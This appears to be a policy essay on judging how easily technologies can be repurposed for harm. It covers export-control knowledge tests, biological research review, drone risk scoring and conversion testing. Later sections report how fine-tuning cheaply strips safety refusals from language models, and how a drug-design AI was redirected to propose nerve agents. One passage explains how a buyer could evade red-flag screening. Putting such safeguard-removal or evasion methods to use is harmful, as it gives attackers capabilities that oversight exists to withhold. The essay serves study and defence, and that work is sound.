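The triggers in Articles 4 and 5 place different duties on the exporter. If the authority informs a company that its goods are or may be intended for one of these uses, the company needs an authorisation. If the company is aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. A company that only has grounds for suspicion has no duty under the regulation, but a member state may pass a law that creates one. A seller in one EU country may therefore have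 to apply for an authorisation for a doubtful order that a seller in another could ship without one.

The definitions leave gaps for a machine like the search drone. Under Article 4, "military end-use" means building an item into listed military goods, or using equipment or unfinished products to make such goods. An army that flew the drone as delivered, to find people hiding in a forest, would not clearly meet this definition. Article 5 covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance through data from information and telecommunication systems. The search drone watches people directly with a camera, so a government that used it to hunt protesters would seem to fall outside that article. A member state could close these gaps by putting such drones on a national list under Article 9.

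In the United States, the equivalent rules are in Part 744 of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS instructs exporters to check their transaction against every prohibition in the part. Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, an exporter needs a licence for anything it knows is intended for the military in Russia or Belarus. For Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the requirement covers only a specified list of items. BIS kept short-endurance drones on that list when it eased other controls on them in August 2026. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item that the exporter knows is for military intelligence in certain countries.

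The American rules cover the user as well as the use, so they apply to the army in the forest, but they can also block harmless uses. "Military end user" includes national police forces. If Nicaragua's national police wanted the search drone for a mountain-rescue unit, BIS would start from a presumption of denial, even if the unit only ever used the drone to find hikers.

Most of these rules depend on what the exporter knows. BIS's definition of "knowledge", as quoted by MassPoint PLLC, covers both positive knowledge and "awareness of a high probability", which officials can infer from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. The drone rule, from the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems* (the eCFR is the government's online code of regulations), goes further. A company that sells motors to a drone factory in a country listed in the rule needs a licence if the drones can fly 300 km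 or if the company can't find out how far they fly.

BIS can also act when the exporter doesn't know of any prohibited use. It may send the company an "is informed" notice, stating that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, a prohibited activity. An official may deliver the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. If the goods are already on a ship, the company must stop and apply for a licence. This lets the government use intelligence about a buyer without first rewriting the list. A company can't treat the lack of a notice as permission, because it must still act on what it knows.

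### Chips for a model that does not exist yet

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied the knowledge test to chips used to train AI models for organisations headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. A licence may be required when someone exports chips to a data-centre operator that will train such a model, when someone transfers chips already abroad to a new user for that purpose, or when an American supports the training. In each case, the person must also know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

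Someone who sells a drone to an army has to foresee one step, but someone who sells chips to a data centre has to foresee who will rent them, what model the customer will train and what a government will then do with that model, which doesn't exist when the chips are sold. A model trained to summarise documents could later summarise intercepted messages, and the chip seller would have no reason to expect it. BIS may also add foreign companies that train such models to its Entity List, a public list of organisations that face special licence requirements, even if those companies have broken no rule. Officials then judge the company's conduct and no longer have to prove what an exporter knew.

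### A sale to an unfamiliar distributor

Suppose an American company makes the search drone with the slower thermal camera so that it can export the drone to most countries without a licence. A trading firm that has never bought from the company orders forty, for delivery to a country under no arms embargo. The firm isn't on any government list. It says it supplies rescue services but doesn't name them.

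BIS guidance for this situation lists 29 "red flags", or signs that a buyer may be planning to divert the goods, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. If no red flag appears, the company may rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to investigate. If one appears, the company must ask about it. It must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use.

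The order so far is only slightly odd. One red flag concerns goods whose ultimate user is uncertain, but its example is chip-making equipment, which the supplier would normally install for a known factory, whereas distributors routinely buy boxed drones for stock. Then the firm declines the training that comes with the drones and asks the company to deliver them to a freight forwarder. Both are on the list of red flags, so the company has to inquire. If the firm replies that its own instructors will do the training and names three rescue teams, and the teams confirm their orders by telephone, the company may ship. If the answers remain vague, it should refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

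A careful buyer could avoid most of this. The red flags are public, so a firm could read them, build a website about mountain rescue, send two employees on the training course and give a warehouse as the delivery address. The seller would then have no reason to ask anything. The procedure tests how well the buyer can pass for a rescue supplier, and a buyer can do that about equally well whether the item is a harmless torch or a drone that would take a day to convert. The procedure works best against buyers who are careless or in a hurry.

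The distributor may also be honest. It may sell thirty-eight drones to rescue teams and the last two, a year later, to a stranger who pays cash. American rules still apply to resale abroad, but the manufacturer would probably never hear of the sale. If the stranger belonged to a gang that robbed migrants, the sale might not fall under the military or weapons rules, since the gang isn't an army and isn't building a missile. Export controls also don't apply to a stalker who buys the drone in a shop in his own country.

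### Counting refusals

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), EU member states recorded 133,470 authorisations and notifications in 2024, worth €77.6 billion, and 487 denials, worth €0.2 billion. Among individual authorisations, "other/non-listed items" accounted for €3.2 billion, or 9 per cent of the value. This figure covers trade that officials allowed, so it gives some idea of how much unlisted trade went through licensing, but not of how many dangerous sales the catch-all rules stopped.

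Even the rate of refusal is uncertain. Dividing the 487 denials by the total number of entries gives less than 0.4 per cent. But about 85 per cent of the entries fall under general authorisations, which let qualifying exporters ship certain goods to certain destinations without a separate decision on each sale. If all the denials concerned individual licences, of which officials granted 18,549, the rate was about 2.6 per cent.

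The Commission reports figures for cyber-surveillance items separately, and these are easier to interpret because there are far fewer applications. Member states received 320 applications, approved 293 and denied 13, or about 4 per cent of those decided. In 2023 they had issued 330 licences and 20 denials. The drop in denials could mean either that officials have become more lenient or that exporters have learned which customers to turn away before applying.

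Nobody can calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many approved sales led to harm or how many refused sales would have been harmless. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 buyers intend harm. One office stops 90 of them and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the other 99,900, making 1,089 refusals. Another office refuses 1,089 applications at random and stops about one harmful buyer. Both offices would report the same number of denials in their annual reports. Because harmful buyers are so rare, even the better office would refuse about eleven innocent buyers for every harmful one, and those innocent buyers would have good reason to complain.

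Reported infringements, which rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, have a similar weakness because the increase could mean more violations or better detection. The equivalent of 415 full-time staff administered the controls in the EU, and authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits during the year.

The war in Ukraine has provided stronger evidence of missed diversion. Investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones found electronic components from Western companies. Each component made and sold after the relevant restrictions began is a case in which someone evaded the controls, or in which a seller or official misjudged a buyer. The other components are weaker evidence, because Russia may have bought them earlier, or they may have been mass-market chips that nobody was checking at the time. The recovered components show that diversion through intermediaries happens, but not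 what share of attempts succeed, because investigators don't see the orders that sellers refused.

The EU's response counts against the view that only the buyer matters. The European Commission reports that in 2024 the EU targeted more organisations linked to Russia's military industry, including some in third countries, and also restricted more "advanced technology items" in light of information from the battlefield. Buyers had proved too easy to disguise, so officials went back to listing items such as chips, which have the same part number whoever orders them.

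### Software without a buyer

The search drone's autopilot code and the weights of its person detector are on the internet. Whoever downloads them does not state an end use, and no seller has an order to check for red flags. Someone converting them to harmful use can install both on another airframe, much as military researchers have already adapted downloaded language models.

American and European law make different exceptions for published material. Certain published information and software is not subject to the US export regulations (BIS, 2024). The end-use rules for goods and software in Part 744 apply only to items subject to those regulations, so neither those rules nor the list covers such software. The European Union exempts software "in the public domain", roughly meaning software that anyone may pass on, from the main categories of its list. But Article 4 covers unlisted items,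 and the regulation counts making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export. As the regulation is worded, a European developer who knew that a missile programme was waiting for a particular release could still have to notify the authorities. In practice a developer rarely knows this, because thousands of strangers may download a model without having to explain why.

Defenders of buyer checks reply that software is of little use on its own. Someone converting it to a harmful use may need expert help, later updates and a machine to run it on, and governments can still control all of these. The point about expert help is strongest. BIS's *Expansion of certain end use and end user controls* (2021) made clear that licence requirements for certain activities of Americans apply even when the items involved are outside the regulations. An American engineer who adapted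 the published detector for Chinese military intelligence would therefore need a licence for the work, although the detector itself needs none. European law controls less of this help. Its rules on technical assistance cover only listed items unless a member state extends them, and they exempt help that consists of passing on information in the public domain.

Control over updates is weaker. The drone company could refuse to support a suspicious customer, but the customer could keep flying the old version, and anyone with the skill could improve the open-source code. The August rule also loosened this control. Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026) reports that under it, much civilian drone software, including operating-software updates, can now be exported to most destinations without a licence.

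How well hardware controls work depends on how much computing power the job needs. Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of advanced chips, and a seller can at least ask who wants them. Fine-tuning a small person detector takes a computer that a student might own. Somebody still has to sell the airframe, so the distributor with the forty drones can check the buyer. For the detector, the last chance to refuse comes before the company publishes the weights. There is no buyer to assess at that point, so a reviewer would have to judge the model itself.

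## The view that experts should review the work before release

The company that makes the search drone can show its person detection model to experts before publishing it and ask them how others could misuse it.

Biologists have had experts review work before release for about twenty years because publishing a paper raises much the same problem as publishing a model. A paper that explains how to change a virus has thousands of readers and no buyer, and the journal can't take it back. People who favour expert review argue that only someone who understands the work can estimate how much more a reader would have to do to cause harm with it.

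### Seven classes of experiment

Much of the American system goes back to the National Academies' 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, better known as the Fink report after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee named seven classes of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carried them out, or at least before anyone published them in full. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change the range of species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon.

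The committee wanted to add this review to the work of existing biosafety committees, which checked genetic-engineering experiments for accident risks at about 400 American institutions. Under the plan, researchers would also tell their local biosafety committee whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The local committee would settle most cases and send the hard ones to a national committee, and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Review would start with the research proposal because, by the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors have usually described the work to colleagues and shown early results at conferences. Journals would run their own checks voluntarily, with advice from a new national board.

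The seven classes identify experiments to review, but they indicate very little about how much effort repurposing the results would take. Most of them describe how dangerous the resulting microbe would be, and an experiment could fall into one of them and still leave an attacker with years of work. The National Academies committee left scientists to judge that effort case by case, and gave this as a main reason for preferring self-governance to regulation. It had looked at three controversial published papers. Many scientists thought that one of them, on making poliovirus from scratch, offered a terrorist no obvious advantage and that the other two carried more risk, a distinction that reviewers could not have drawn from a list of forbidden techniques.

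The committee also admitted that expertise in one field may not be enough to judge what a result means in another. This would be a serious problem when reviewing work on the search drone, because an engineer who trains detectors knows how they fail in fog but may have no idea how a gang picks its victims.

### What "directly misapplied" means

Reviewers also need to know when a risk is large enough to act on. In a talk on the new federal policy, Patterson (2012) noted that most life-science research could conceivably be misused one day, so the government wanted to find the subset that someone could readily misuse. It called this subset "dual-use research of concern", using "dual-use" in the broad sense of having both beneficial and harmful uses.

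The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the US health department's emergency-preparedness office (ASPR), reproduces the definition. The definition covers research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat". The threat must also have broad potential consequences, for instance for public health or agriculture. The reviewer judges the risk of misuse on current understanding, so a misuse that depends on a future discovery doesn't count.

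The word "directly" in the definition concerns how much work it would take to turn a published result to harm. A reviewer has to estimate that work and decide whether it is little enough to count as direct, but the definition gives no unit for the work and no cut-off. Two virologists could agree that misusing a result would take a trained person eight months and still disagree about whether that was direct.

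The search drone's detector, though not life-science research, shows what the wording would catch. Anyone who downloaded it and put it on a drone with a thermal camera could immediately use it to follow a person at night. That misuse is very direct, but a stalker with one victim is not a threat with broad consequences. An armed swarm that used the detector to choose its targets might have broad consequences, but the misuse would be less direct, because the attacker would first have to supply the weapons, the aircraft and a way to turn detections into attacks. A reviewer who read the wording strictly could clear the detector in both cases.

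### American policy from 2012 to 2026

The March 2012 policy narrowly limited reviewers' discretion. According to HHS, the health department, it applied to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. Research on any other microbe fell outside the policy, regardless of an expert's opinion. A 2014 policy gave research institutions their own duties, and 2017 guidance on pathogens that might cause a pandemic called for a health department panel to review some of the work on them.

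Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that that panel reviewed only a handful of experiments, allowed almost all of them, and never vetted American-funded work on coronaviruses in Wuhan that it should have seen. The small number of cases and refusals could mean that dangerous proposals are rare, or equally that the wrong proposals reached the panel.

Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that a White House policy issued in May 2024 would require special review for more studies, though fewer than under a proposal from the year before. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to revise or replace it. The NIH then announced that it would end support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign entities in countries of concern or without adequate oversight,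 and suspend support for the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. Gain-of-function research alters a microbe in ways that give it new or stronger properties. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts called the order's wording vague and too broad.

The replacement came on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Five of the outcomes correspond closely to classes in the Fink report. The other two are making people, animals or plants more susceptible to a microbe, and bringing back an eradicated or extinct one. The policy drops the list of 15 agents and describes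 the change as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

The definition also no longer includes the words "directly misapplied". An accident in a careful laboratory could have significant negative consequences just as an attack could, so a reviewer can decide without estimating how much work an attacker would have to do. Under the policy, experts must expect the outcome with more than trivial likelihood, and one that is "technically possible, but highly unlikely" doesn't count. But this test concerns what the experiment might produce, not what somebody might later do with it.

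Researchers make the first assessment of their own projects, in writing, before they apply for funding. If a project might qualify, a panel of at least five experts at their institution helps them weigh its risks and benefits. A single national body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raised no concern. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, but reporting too readily may mean waiting months for an answer. It is unclear whether researchers will end up reporting too little or too much.

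The policy set a deadline of 18 October 2026 for the national body. One passage set a deadline of 17 November for the agencies' guidance, but another allows 180 days, which runs into January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* states that the funding suspension will end once both the body and the guidance are in place. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the projects that researchers had flagged were still on hold in September.

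The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). If a supporter of stricter controls can't predict what the reviewers will do, an applicant probably can't either.

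The policy also leaves out most purely computational research, including software and models that design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The field with the longest experience of reviewing work before release has therefore largely exempted models from its newest review for now, though a White House office will convene a group to watch developments in computational research.

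### Two frameworks for scoring ease of misuse

Other experts have tried to break the judgement into parts. In *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, proposed that an assessor consider how accessible a technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm it could do and how soon somebody could misuse it. Ease of misuse depends partly on how much tacit knowledge is needed, meaning skill that people learn by practice and can't get from a paper. Tucker then asks how governable the technology is, which depends partly on whether it is hardware, software or know-how, and how far it has already spread between countries.

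*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a later National Academies study for the US defence department, compared a range of biological capabilities under four headings: usability of the technology, usability as a weapon, requirements of the actors, and potential for mitigation. The table below groups the criteria of both schemes by what they measure.

| | Tucker (2012) | National Academies (2018) |
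|---|---|---|
| Repurposing cost | Accessibility; ease of misuse; how soon misuse could happen | Ease of use; rate of development; barriers to use; synergy with other technologies; cost; production and delivery; access to expertise; access to resources; size of organisation needed |
| Standard of performance | None | Predictability of results |
| Size of the harm | Magnitude of potential harm | Scope of casualties |
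| Prospects for control or defence | Form; maturity; convergence with other technologies; rate of advance; international spread | Preventing an attack; recognising one; tracing the attacker; limiting the consequences |

A few criteria would fit in more than one row. For example, a mature technology is harder for governments to hold back, and it takes less work to misuse because someone has already fixed its faults.

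The 2018 scheme is more useful for estimating how much money or time repurposing would take, because it separates what a technology demands from what an attacker already has. A reviewer could use it to record that the search drone's detector needs little expertise and no organisation, since one person with a laptop could run it. Neither scheme gives a formula for calculating the money or time from its criteria. If an assessor combines the criteria into one level of concern, that level no longer shows how hard repurposing would be. A technology that is easy to misuse for something minor can then receive the same rating as one that is very hard to misuse for something terrible, even though the two call for different precautions.

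### The same board, four months apart

The best-known test of expert review involved H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but by 2011 had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which grew out of a proposal in the Fink report, whether the journals should publish them.

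Late in 2011 the board unanimously advised publishing the papers without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. At the end of March 2012 it considered revised versions and voted unanimously for publishing the Wisconsin paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the Rotterdam one. The health secretary's agreement, dated 20 April, appears in NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. Both papers came out within a few months.

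In four months the board went from one unanimous view of the Wisconsin paper to the opposite unanimous view. This is weaker evidence against the reliability of expert judgement than it first appears, because reviewers should be willing to change their minds when they get new information. The revised papers clarified what the viruses could and couldn't do, and the board had heard more about the risks and about how the results might help people watching for dangerous strains in the wild. The board also seems to have changed its estimate of how hard the work would be to repurpose, because it concluded in March that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse.

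The split over the Rotterdam paper is better evidence of disagreement, since all eighteen voters had the same manuscript and the same briefings. The chance that two voters picked at random were on opposite sides is 72 in 153, or 47 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for a nine-to-nine split. So if the government had asked two members instead of eighteen, it would have had nearly an even chance of getting contradictory advice.

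Nobody can check which verdict was right. No known attack has used either paper, but such attacks are so rare that this is little evidence for publication over redaction.

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018) measured how well expert reviewers agree, although they were judging merit, not misuse. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications, with several reviewers for each. The reviewers didn't agree on the quality of the applications, in either their scores or their written comments. They also differed in how they turned the same number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, even though they all had the same instructions. All the applications were good enough to win funding, so a more varied set might have produced more agreement. Still, these were specialists doing a familiar task on a familiar scale, and I would be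 surprised if estimating an unknown attacker's workload were easier.

### Scoring the search drone

Robotics has no counterpart to biology's biosafety committees. Righetti and Boulanin point out that preprint servers for biology and medicine screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks, while a roboticist can upload drone software without anyone asking for a risk assessment. They propose that roboticists assess their own work before release and offer a method for doing so.

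The assessor first estimates how likely misuse is. This depends on the nature and maturity of the work, since a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than a finished software package. It also depends on how the work is released, because a documented public repository reaches more people than a paywalled paper, and on the expertise needed to reuse it. The assessor then judges how severe the harm would be, considering who would suffer it, how far it would spread, whether it would recur and whether it would follow directly from the misuse. In an example risk matrix, the assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. The result points towards accepting the risk, reducing it, passing it on (for instance by alerting a government) or avoiding it by not publishing.

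Suppose the drone company asks a computer-vision researcher and a former police officer to score its detector and its autopilot. Both are sensible and have read the instructions.

| | Police officer | Vision researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: harm in mind | Following someone at night | Choosing people to attack |
| Detector: likelihood | 3, works as downloaded | 1, needs retraining, a weapon and a link between them |
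| Detector: severity | 2, grave for a few victims | 3, deaths |
| **Detector: score** | **6** | **3** |
| Autopilot: harm in mind | Flying a payload into a crowd | Flying a payload into a crowd |
| Autopilot: likelihood | 3, free, mature and documented | 2, somebody must still build the aircraft and payload |
| Autopilot: severity | 3, many people in one place | 2, a small aircraft carries little |
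| **Autopilot: score** | **9** | **4** |

The disagreement about the detector comes from the choice of harmful task, and most of it would probably have disappeared if the company had named the task. Naming the task wouldn't help with the autopilot, because the reviewers already agree on it. They differ over how much the remaining work would deter an attacker and how bad the result would be, and the instructions don't settle either point. Righetti and Boulanin rate drone flight software as riskier than an open-source surgical robot, because people are more likely to misuse it directly and it can cause harm over a wider area. That comparison supports the officer's ranking, but not necessarily her score of 9.

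A reviewer's view of armies also affects the score, because open-source flight software is already used in war. A reviewer who counts every wartime flight as misuse has to give the autopilot a 3 for likelihood, but one who considers some of those flights legitimate defence may not have to.

Even with agreed scores, the company might not know what to do. In the printed matrix, the cells label a score of 3 as medium, but the key underneath puts it in the low band. The key also puts 6 in both the medium and high bands. These look like slips, but they affect both of the detector's scores.

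The proposal is more helpful on what to do next because it treats openness as a matter of degree. The company could withhold the detector's documentation, release it in stages while watching for misuse, or publish a weaker version that recognises only people lying still. It could leave out problematic details, as researchers did when they reported that a drug-discovery model could propose toxic molecules. It could also require people to identify themselves and state their intended use before downloading, as companies that sell synthetic genes require of buyers, though people could lie in either case. The autopilot's code is already public, so a score of 9 could affect only the next version.

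### Reviewing a capability as it moves

Any review before release depends on a description of what the system is for, and that description can go out of date. In the November 2026 study of drone swarms, Longo argues that reviewers should follow capabilities as they move between rescue, policing, border control and military use. Equipment from exceptional military settings can later be used in ordinary policing, and a civilian rescue project can make a later military one cheaper and easier to defend in public.

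Longo's more original point is that categories, like machines, can be transferred from one use to another. A "vulnerability assessment" means one thing for flood victims and another for migrants at a border or for enemy targets. Changing the search drone's label for the people it finds from "casualty" to "suspicious" would take almost no effort, and none of the scores in the table above would show it.

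The study therefore gives developers questions instead of scores. Two of these questions are who defines the labels that an interface puts on people, and whether the same software is meant to locate both "victims" and "enemy forces". Longo adds that "not decided yet" is often the most useful answer, because the developer can still make the choice well. Ethical review should continue throughout development instead of ending in a single approval, and developers should design the data and access rights to limit what the system can be used for.

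This is good advice for a company that keeps control of its system. The company could refuse an update that adds the new label, or at least notice that a customer had asked for one. The advice helps much less after the company has published the weights, since the people who change the labels then have no reason to tell anyone. The evidence is also limited, because Longo's study is a narrative review that selects literature for its relevance, within a project that develops swarms for both soldiers and first responders. It shows plausible ways that rescue systems could come to be used for coercion, but not how often this happens, and Longo presents the design recommendations as working hypotheses.

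### Guesses on a scale of one to three

Critics of expert review can grant that the reviewers are knowledgeable and still object to their scores. The scores are ordinal, so a 3 is worse than a 2 by an unspecified amount. Multiplying them treats the gaps between scores as known.

The error can be large. Suppose low, medium and high likelihood stand for chances of 1, 10 and 50 per cent, and the three levels of severity stand for 1, 10 and 1,000 people hurt. A misuse with low likelihood and high severity scores 3 and hurts ten people on average. One with medium likelihood and medium severity scores 4 and hurts one person on average. One with high likelihood and medium severity scores 6 and hurts five. The most harmful of the three therefore ranks lowest in the matrix. Other numbers could give a different order, and the reviewers have not said which numbers they mean.

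Defenders of expert review reply that somebody has to think of a task before it can be tested. The history of the Fink report gives this reply some support. In 2004, the report listed experiments that would help a pathogen spread or change the species it infects, and seven years later two groups submitted the H5N1 papers. The experts had identified this kind of experiment in advance, without any test to rely on. But they were working within their own field. All seven classes of experiments on the list concerned microbes and their toxins, and the committee expected that others would have to extend it. The 2026 policy mentions mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which were not on the 2004 list.

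Experts have a fair record of identifying ways to do harm, especially when the panel includes people who know the potential attackers as well as the technology. They have a much weaker record of judging how hard those harms would be to carry out, and rating difficulty from 1 to 3 makes it hard for them to improve because no later event can prove a 2 wrong. A reviewer could instead estimate that a hobbyist with $300 would need two weekends to make the detector follow one person across a dark hillside. That may be just as much of a guess, but someone could test it.

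## The view that evaluators should attempt the conversion

People who favour this approach want evaluators to attempt the conversion themselves before anyone sells or publishes the system, and to report what it took. They argue that what it takes to repurpose a system has to be measured, because specification sheets and buyers' paperwork don't show it and experts can only guess. For example, one way to check an estimate that a hobbyist could convert the search drone's detector in two weekends is to give a hobbyist the detector and see whether two weekends is enough.

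### Two studies from 2022

The best-known attempt began when a Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that designs drugs with AI, to give a conference talk on how its technology could be misused. The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and uses other models to predict what each would do in the body. It normally penalises molecules predicted to be toxic, but Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues changed it to reward them instead.

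MegaSyn took less than six hours on the company's own server to generate 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, according to the 2022 paper, which Ekins reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The molecules included the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained no nerve agents.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so a later review of drug-design methods, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, treats the experiment as evidence that the software was easy to redirect, not that the molecules are toxic. The true number of poisons is probably well below 40,000, because a search for the molecules that a predictor rates as most toxic will also pick up some that it rated wrongly.

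In *A different shade of grey* (2022), the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay agreed that the redirection was easy, putting it at a few hours and about $100 of rented computing, but argued that the real obstacles come later. Someone has to find an affordable way to make the molecule in quantity, and a weapon needs other properties besides toxicity. The six hours cover only proposing molecules that a model predicts to be toxic, which is much easier than making a chemical weapon. They also exclude the years that the company had already spent building the generator and learning to use it.

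In the same year, Henderson and colleagues proposed using such attempts as a standard measure of how hard a model is to convert, and then making models harder to convert. They wanted a model to be so unhelpful for a chosen harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the simulated attacker did badly, while preserving the model's ability to recognise professions, its permitted task. Real fine-tuning to recognise gender, the forbidden task, then worked about as well as fine-tuning a model with random weights. Simulating 16 training steps was enough to hold back an attacker who took up to 1,000.

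The researchers also tried an older method, which removes information about gender from the model without simulating an attacker. It had no apparent effect after fine-tuning. This is a good argument for attempting the conversion, because a developer who skipped the attempt might have believed the older method worked. However, the experiment used a very small model, and the defenders knew in advance which task the attacker wanted.

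### How a conversion test works

The evaluator first names the harmful task and the standard of performance, then decides what resources to assume the attacker has. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of attacker. Ordinary users run a model unmodified, skilled developers can alter it on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and well-resourced actors have money and data comparable to the original developer's. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* divides would-be chemical attackers into three levels by resources, and places Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, only in the middle one.

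Next, the evaluator trains the system within that budget and scores it on examples that it didn't see in training, since it might have memorised the others. The evaluator has to report the budget with the score, because an attacker with the weights can train for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, found that most of the defences they tested weakened when training continued.

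A score means little without a baseline. Henderson and colleagues write their comparison with random weights as two subtractions:

data saving with n examples = best score starting from the system − best score starting from random weights

computing saving at score p = computing needed from random weights − computing needed from the system

In both formulas, the attacker can use the same range of methods from either starting point. A result of zero or less means that the system did not help the attacker.

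Studies report the cost itself in several units, and each of them can make a conversion look cheaper than it was.

| Unit | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Items in the training set, such as labelled pictures | How hard each one was to obtain |
| Training steps | Adjustments to the weights, each after a small batch of examples | The size of the batch |
| Tokens | Pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model processes | The quality of the text |
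| Computing hours | Number of chips multiplied by hours of use | The type of chip; failed runs |
| Dollars | Price of computing, and sometimes of data and labour | Equipment the attacker already owns |
| Expert time | Hours that skilled people spend preparing data and fixing faults | How skilled they are |

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a language model on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, in batches of ten, and goes through the whole set three times. That takes 300 training steps and 1.5 million tokens. If eight chips finish in half an hour, the run uses four chip-hours, which cost $12 at $3 each. But the evaluator may have tried 50 settings before one worked, which brings the total to $600, and a specialist may have spent a week writing the examples. Evaluators could therefore report that the same conversion took $12, or that it took $600 and a week of a specialist's time.

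### Willing and able

A language model can fail at a harmful task because it refuses or because it doesn't know how. Attackers can address refusal by undoing the model's safety training, and lack of ability by fine-tuning it to perform better at the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists these methods separately.

Removing a system's refusals can take far less effort than giving it a capability it lacks. A model trained on a great deal of virology that refuses to discuss it may need only a little more training to become dangerous. If the model was trained on no virology, removing its refusals will make it answer every question, but most of its answers will be wrong. The search drone has roughly equivalent obstacles. A geofence keeps it away from a stadium it could easily reach, and its motors are too weak to lift 50 kg however it is programmed.

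An evaluator who tests only the released model may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Removing the refusals for a few dollars can lead to the opposite mistake, where the evaluator announces that a weapon costs a few dollars after producing only a model that no longer refuses.

### The price of willingness

In 2023 two groups reported how little it cost to make a model comply with harmful requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 in fees, was enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Simon Lermen and colleagues did the same to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with one GPU and less than $200. Both models are now out of date, and neither figure includes the researchers' time.

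The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses such results to argue that the weakness affects any model that customers can fine-tune, not only models with published weights. But a hosting company can cut off customers who abuse the service.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure what an attacker gains once a model complies with harmful requests. They published software that removes a model's safeguards in several ways and tests the model before and after. In their main demonstration, they fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama 3 family, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, each on the same 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

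They then took two measurements. For knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions about biology that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. They read off which answer the model considered likeliest, so that a refusal couldn't hide what it knew. For willingness, they used 283 openly dangerous questions about biological weapons and counted how often the model complied. Multiplying the two gives a score for "effective dangerous capabilities":

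effective capability = accuracy × compliance

With safeguards in place, most of the models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, though the 70-billion-parameter model complied much more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95 per cent and hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest. At 95 per cent compliance, those figures would give scores of 0.52 and 0.81. The gap in score between the safeguarded and stripped versions therefore widened with size mainly because the larger models had more knowledge to release.

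The attacker needs the same 51 examples for each model, but the equipment required varies. A machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which is far beyond a hobbyist's means, couldn't fine-tune the largest model with the toolkit, so the researchers had to write separate code to fine-tune a compressed version.

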